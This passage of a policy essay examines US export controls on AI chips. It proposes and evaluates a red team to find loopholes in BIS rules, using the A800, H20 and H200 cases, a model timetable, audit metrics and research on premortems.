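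The rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but on the afternoon of November 5, BIS filed a notice extending the suspension. The notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason for the extension and misdates the original rule by ten days. It also states that BIS has not yet considered the public comments, more than a year after the comment period closed. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce. As of early December, the suspension runs until January 10, 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again. Exporters have now had to prepare twice for a rule that may never be enforced for long.

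Before BIS issues a rule like this, the State Department and intelligence agencies should estimate what supplies China could withhold and how long American manufacturers could manage without them. The White House should then decide whether it would keep the rule if China withheld those supplies. If it wouldn't, a narrower repair is probably better, because suspending a rule after retaliation may encourage more of it. In this case, officials could have added the most important subsidiaries to the Entity List by name, which the committee that manages the list can do by majority vote.

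BIS may struggle to organize such an assessment itself. Bloomberg reported that the bureau's International Policy Office, which worked with allies and worked on controls affecting American adversaries, had no staff left.

### The case for stability

Companies also object to frequent changes of policy, and the AI Diffusion Rule is their best example. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. It required licenses for chips in most of the world and controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. By Burga's count, only 18 countries faced no restrictions on AI chips.

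Industry and several allied governments protested. A common objection was that wide restrictions would push buyers toward foreign chips and encourage manufacturers to remove American parts from their products. Burga shared that concern but also thought the rule was too loose in places. He pointed out that a company in a partly restricted country could receive 1,700 H100s a year, worth roughly $42.5 million, without a license, while a smuggler could set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars. A complicated rule could therefore burden honest buyers in most of the world and still be cheap to evade.

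After the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, Nazak Nikakhtar, who had carried out the under secretary's duties during Trump's first term, praised the move from country limits to confidential case-by-case requirements. But companies outside a confidential arrangement can't use it to plan their own sales. Bloomberg reported that Commerce later withdrew its most recent attempt to replace the rule.

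The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear until then whether the parts that repeated earlier guidance still applied.

The confusion may have opened a gap in the controls. The February 2025 text of BIS's end-use rule covered sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Germany, but only for the weaker chips in paragraph 3A090.b. BIS had apparently left out the stronger chips because the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for them almost everywhere. Once BIS stopped enforcing that rule, an exporter could argue that for such a sale the weaker chips needed a license but the stronger ones didn't. BIS's May 2026 guidance was probably meant to settle this question. A red team should review the withdrawal of a rule as carefully as a new rule, because other rules may depend on the withdrawn one.

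Sudden changes also cost companies money. When the H20 requirement arrived, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It might have built fewer H20s if BIS had announced a date for reviewing its treatment of inference chips. Nvidia also could not ship $2.5 billion of chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next, but those figures are a worse measure of the cost of surprise because any effective control would have prevented the sales.

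Stability matters most for definitions and for the choice of what to measure, because companies build their compliance systems around them. It matters less for a threshold that has plainly stopped working. BIS could update its thresholds once a year and act between updates only when waiting would allow too many sales. If the startup shipped 5,000 chips a month and the next update were seven months away, waiting would allow 35,000 sales, enough to justify an emergency rule. At 200 chips a month, waiting would allow 1,400 sales, and BIS could reasonably leave the change to the annual update.

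### A model timetable

The timetable below is for an urgent gap that needs a new limit. It gives BIS and the team two weeks each for their main reviews.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The team sends its finding and a proposed repair to BIS, the Commerce Secretary and the National Security Council (NSC) |
| 3 | BIS sends letters to companies that sell or plan to sell the product, if the legal conditions are met |
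| 15 | BIS accepts or rejects the finding in writing |
| 16–45 | Departments agree on a response, BIS drafts it, and the State Department and intelligence agencies assess retaliation |
| 46–60 | The team and the other departments review the draft |
| 61–74 | BIS answers the team's findings and corrects the text, and the President notifies Congress |
| 75 | BIS publishes an interim final rule that takes effect the same day |
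| 135 | The comment period ends |
| 225 | BIS publishes its answers to the comments and a final rule, and the letters expire |

If BIS rejects the finding on day 15, it should give the Secretary its reasons and publish a short summary once doing so would no longer help buyers. For an ordinary gap, the letters are unnecessary and the new limit can wait for the annual update.

Officials reportedly understood the A800 problem by the end of December 2022. If they had started this timetable on January 1, 2023, the new rule would have taken effect in mid-March and stopped almost 180,000 of the estimated 237,500 A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold. Nvidia was the only company selling these chips, so officials could instead have sent it a letter on the third day, which would have stopped about 208,000.

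The 30 days for agreement and drafting are the least realistic part of the timetable. Departments that disagree about how aggressive to be won't reach agreement just because there is a schedule. The NSC should therefore set the deadline and send any remaining dispute to the President on day 45, with the team's estimate of how many chips each further month of delay would let through.

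## Judging whether the team improves the rules

A team could meet every deadline in that timetable and still miss important gaps in the rules. An outside auditor, most likely GAO, would have to compare what the team reported with what companies later did. Six measures would cover most of that comparison.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Days from a dated finding to the first large shipments through the gap | Warn vaguely about everything | Count only findings that explain how the gap works |
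| Gaps found in advance | Share of all gaps used within two years that the team had reported | Define "gap" so that it leaves out the misses | Have someone outside the team list the gaps |
| False alarms | Share of findings that describe no real problem | Report only obvious gaps | Read this figure beside the share of gaps found |
| Harmless trade caught | Value of harmless sales that a rule delays or stops | Count license applications but not abandoned sales | Survey exporters |
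| Findings answered on time | Share with a written answer within ten working days | Reply "noted" | Count only a dated plan or a reasoned rejection |
| Days from finding to repair | Days until the updated rule takes effect | Log the finding late, or call weak guidance a repair | Start from the first draft of the finding, and retest the repaired rule |

The last two measures depend mainly on officials, so a poor result there isn't necessarily the team's fault.

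The team can make false alarms easier to judge by estimating, for each gap it finds, the probability that a company will use it. The auditor scores the outcome as 1 if a company did and 0 if none did, squares the difference between that score and the probability, and averages the results across all the gaps. A lower average is better. If companies use three gaps out of ten, a team that gave each gap a 30 percent chance averages 0.21, and a team that gave each one a 90 percent chance averages 0.57.

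This method fails when BIS closes a gap before anyone uses it, because the team's best work then looks like a false alarm. For those cases, engineers from outside the team should judge whether a company could have built the product and sold it at a profit.

The sample will also stay small for years, because major chip rules are infrequent. If a team found six of the first ten gaps in advance, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent.

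### Backtesting the rules of 2022 and 2023

A backtest can give earlier results. It applies the team's method to a past rule, using only evidence available at the time. The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 are good candidates because companies have since revealed many gaps in them.

Reviewers of the first rule should see only evidence available by October 6, 2022, the day before BIS released the rule. They would get the draft, its purpose, the published specifications of Nvidia's chips and BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, when Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of the H100, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). So a real team would have had months to test the limits against both the A100 and the H100.

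For the second rule, the evidence should stop at October 16, 2023. This cutoff excludes SemiAnalysis's November article on the H20 but allows a September 2023 article by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, which *Whack-a-Chip* cites for its criticism of the 2022 limit on links between chips. Nvidia had been selling the A800 for almost a year when the September article was published, so the article doesn't show that outsiders saw the gap in that limit in advance.

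Hindsight is the main difficulty, because most chip engineers now know about the A800 and the H20. The organizers could disguise the rules by renaming the products and multiplying every speed and limit by the same secret number. They could also recruit engineers who work on other hardware, ask them afterward whether they recognized the rule, and report results separately for those who did. They should include some sound rules too, because reviewers who know that a gap exists will keep looking until they find it.

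The test needs a comparison group too, or a good result might mean only that the gaps were easy to find. Half the teams would write the rule as inequalities and search for designs that comply with it. The others would get the same documents and the same time but review the draft as officials in another department normally would. Each team could submit up to ten findings, in order of importance. Judges who don't know which kind of team wrote a finding would then compare it with the problems that later emerged, using this scoring sheet:

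- Three points for explaining how a problem works, or one point for only naming the topic.
- One extra point for ranking it in the top three.
- One extra point for a fix that would have worked.
- Minus one point for each false alarm.

The scores below are invented, for one team of each kind reviewing the 2022 rule.

| Problem that later emerged | Red team | Ordinary reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slower links | 5 | 1 |
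| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | 3 | 0 |
| Rented computing power | 4 | 4 |
| Orders placed through other companies | 0 | 1 |
| Telecommunications equipment covered by mistake | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | −5 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

In this example, the red team wins by a point because it worked out that Nvidia could slow the links and leave the processor unchanged. If the scoring deducted two points for each false alarm, the ordinary reviewers would win 7 to 4. The organizers therefore have to set the scoring before they see any answers, and should publish every row as well as the total.

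Comparing one team of each kind would show very little. Suppose ordinary reviewers find the slow-link gap half the time and red teams find it 80 percent of the time. An experiment would need about 39 teams of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, which is more than 300 people at four per team. A university might run that experiment with engineering students, but BIS could never recruit that many experienced chip designers, so a test with professionals could detect only a very large effect.

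The 2023 rule is harder to score fairly, because nobody could be sure at the time how important inference would become. A reviewer who gave a chip like the H20 a 30 percent chance of causing problems might have judged the evidence well, even though the H20 went on sale four months later.

BIS could avoid hindsight altogether by testing a new rule. A red team and a group of ordinary reviewers could each review the November 2026 rule on rented computing power and seal their findings, and an auditor could open them two years later.

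### What research shows about organized criticism

No published experiment appears to have tested a red team for regulations. The closest research covers assigned critics and premortems, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why.

Advocates often claim that premortems make people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In *The premortem*, Collins traces this figure to a 1989 experiment in which people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

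Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students reviewed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan deserves less confidence, and the experiment could not show whether it did.

The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared premortems with brainstorming and reported that premortems were superior in three of its hypothesis tests. According to Collins, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel scored their answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting rare, serious problems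 that planners had missed in the real case. This task is close to a red team's work, but the experiment had only about 20 teams.

Other results are mixed. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis with three experiments, 52 Army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after premortems than after the standard military review, and took no longer. But 72 people who reviewed an engineering plan produced no more reasons for failure or solutions with a premortem than by imagining a worst case. In a third experiment, with 82 people, premortems did produce more reasons. EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favored the method, but it had chosen the site because people there already considered the method a success.

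In studies with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021, *Problems with Premortems*) found that people who did a premortem became less confident about their predictions and goals, but blamed their imagined failures on bad luck and other things outside their control. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Officials who imagine that their rule has failed might likewise blame Nvidia or smugglers instead of their own definitions, which is a reason to have outsiders do the review.

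Assigned critics seem to help groups make better decisions. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarizes earlier research in which groups did better with an assigned critic, or with two sides arguing for opposing plans, than with expert advice alone. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, each group member held different pieces of the relevant information. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

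People who really disagree may help a team more than someone assigned to object. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision that they could get right only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members all started out favoring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, and dissent improved the decisions. In a separate experiment with 201 employees and managers, mixed opinions did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. A team leader should therefore hire people who actually disagree about chip controls, not just tell someone to object.

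These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and nobody's career depended on the answer. Evidence from government is thinner and less encouraging. Moran's *Red Team or Red Herring* examines a Pentagon group that reassessed intelligence on terrorism before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The group did not help the intelligence agencies avoid their failure in Iraq, and Moran concludes that the case casts further doubt on red teams in policy settings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes 2016 military guidance that makes a red team's independence from the planners a condition of success. Yet a former member of US Central Command's red team writes in War on the Rocks that the military invested in red teaming for a time and then stopped.

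Candor also conflicts with auditing. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems in government only with trusted colleagues and kept no written record, because the results might leak to the press or Congress. They also worried that participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. But an auditor can't score unwritten findings. The team could discuss ideas freely without notes and record only the findings it sends to officials, although the auditor would then never learn which good ideas the team had dropped.

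### Are hardware controls futile?

A team could score well on all of this and still be improving rules that don't achieve their purpose. *Whack-a-Chip* argued in November 2024 that better software would keep defeating limits on hardware. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent had just released and said it had trained on H20s. Tencent's published code was consistent with that, since it relied on software that runs only on Nvidia chips and on a method of sharing memory between chips that Nvidia offers only on its data center products.

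This is strong evidence that the 2023 threshold had a gap, but much weaker evidence that no threshold can work. *Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to match the peak processing speed of one H100. Better software made the weaker chips usable, but Tencent still had to buy and power far more of them.

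Events since then support parts of both sides. DeepSeek's R1 showed again how much a Chinese lab could do with limited hardware. But by December 2025 DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips to train its models, according to press reports cited by the House Select Committee on China (2025). In 2026 several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Huawei couldn't meet demand for its own chips. This demand suggests that advanced hardware still matters despite improvements in software.

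Chatham House argues more broadly that rising demand encourages smuggling, that developers can now improve models without more computing power, and that countries also benefit from using AI widely, which doesn't always require the best chips. It accepts that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It proposes adding to the existing controls with new ones on the computing power used for training, on who can run advanced models and at what scale, and on access through the cloud. Each new control would need its own definitions and thresholds, so a red team would have more rules to test.

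*Whack-a-Chip* also recommends work that a red team could do. It proposes that the government train models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese labs can achieve, and that it keep updating these tests.

Another version of the futility argument is that controls speed up China's own chip industry. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* calls them "at best a short-term palliative". It adds that controls work better on chipmaking machines, which are heavy and hard to install, than on chips, which are small and easy to hide. ITIF, another Washington think tank, agrees that controls on machines work better in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. In May 2025, it cited forecasts that Huawei's newest chips would match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. In reply, the House Select Committee on China pointed to the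 finding that key parts of Huawei's 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, so the chip was weak evidence of what China could make alone.

ITIF also complains that the government punished Nvidia for following the rules by restricting the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with them. A red team that finds gaps quickly could make this problem worse by causing more frequent rule changes. It can reduce the problem only by finding gaps before a rule comes out, which is another reason for the auditor to measure warning time.

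The argument that export controls are futile would gain support if Chinese labs limited to lawful chips kept pace with leading American labs at similar cost, and stopped seeking restricted chips. It would lose support if their models fell further behind whenever BIS closed a large gap in the rules and caught up whenever it loosened a limit. Because software also improves over time, researchers would need to observe several such changes to separate the effect of the rules from that of better software.

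### Would better analysis change anything?

Other critics think that controls can work but that a lack of analysis isn't what limits them. CSIS argued in 2024 that the main weakness was enforcement. Reporters had found at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions worth more than $100 million, and BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police all the exports it regulates.

Those networks account for at least $800 million. Nvidia's lawful H20 sales before April 2025 come to about $13 billion at $10,000 a chip, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for 2025. The smuggling figure is only a minimum, but the comparison suggests that a gap in a rule can matter more than a gap in enforcement. Enforcement becomes more important after officials close the gap and buyers turn to smugglers. If an auditor found that smuggled and illegally diverted chips regularly outnumbered those sold through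 gaps in the rules, BIS would do better to hire investigators than engineers.

Politics is a more serious objection, and the best test of it is the decision to allow H200 sales, which President Trump announced on December 8, 2025. He had concluded that the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered comparable AI systems, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them.

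The comparison relied on CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that reportedly performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Representative Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, disputed this reasoning in a letter four days later. He wrote that Huawei's system outperforms Nvidia's but uses more than five times as many chips. He argued that AI development therefore depends on the total computing power China can assemble, and he doubted that Huawei could make its chips in quantity without foreign suppliers. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also argued from public data that Huawei could not catch up. Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by January 15, 2026. According to Tang and Tran, BIS formalized the new policy on January 13.

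A red team could have checked the claims about Huawei's system and its output in a few days, but its answer might not have changed the decision to allow H200 sales. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months, and Trump announced the sales after a summit with China's president, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that some officials saw the H200 as a compromise because Nvidia had wanted to sell a version of its newer Blackwell chip. Within a week of the announcement, White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), but the administration went ahead. Under Secretary Kessler later pressed BIS staff to approve sales faster, according to three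 people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Still, the reported reason for the decision was a technical judgment that others could check. A red team would have been useful if officials believed that judgment, but probably not if they used it to justify a choice they had already made.

The results so far depend more on Beijing than on Washington. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been minimal. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, but said in November that it had stopped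 shipping them.

Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, the count may include chips it hadn't yet sold, or one of the figures may be wrong. An auditor trying to measure exposure would have to resolve the discrepancy first.

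A deeper problem, according to Tang and Tran, is that the government has not said whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape how it develops. A red team can't judge whether the H200 policy failed without knowing which of these goals it was meant to serve. Trade talks have added to the confusion by leading to reversed decisions and unclear directions for BIS staff, according to Bloomberg's sources in the Transport Topics reprint. A team that mostly finds gaps may also have trouble persuading Kessler, who told a House hearing in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

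If officials disclosed the analysis behind the H200 decision, it could show whether better analysis might have changed the outcome. If they had an accurate estimate of Huawei's output and approved the sales anyway, politics was the limit. If they had no such estimate, or changed the terms after seeing one, better analysis could have mattered. For later rules, an auditor could compare how long BIS takes to fix the gaps the team finds. If BIS accepts most findings promptly but still takes a year to fix the rules, more engineers won't help. If fixes become faster only for rules that play no part in trade talks, the team is useful for those rules, and its budget should reflect how many there are.
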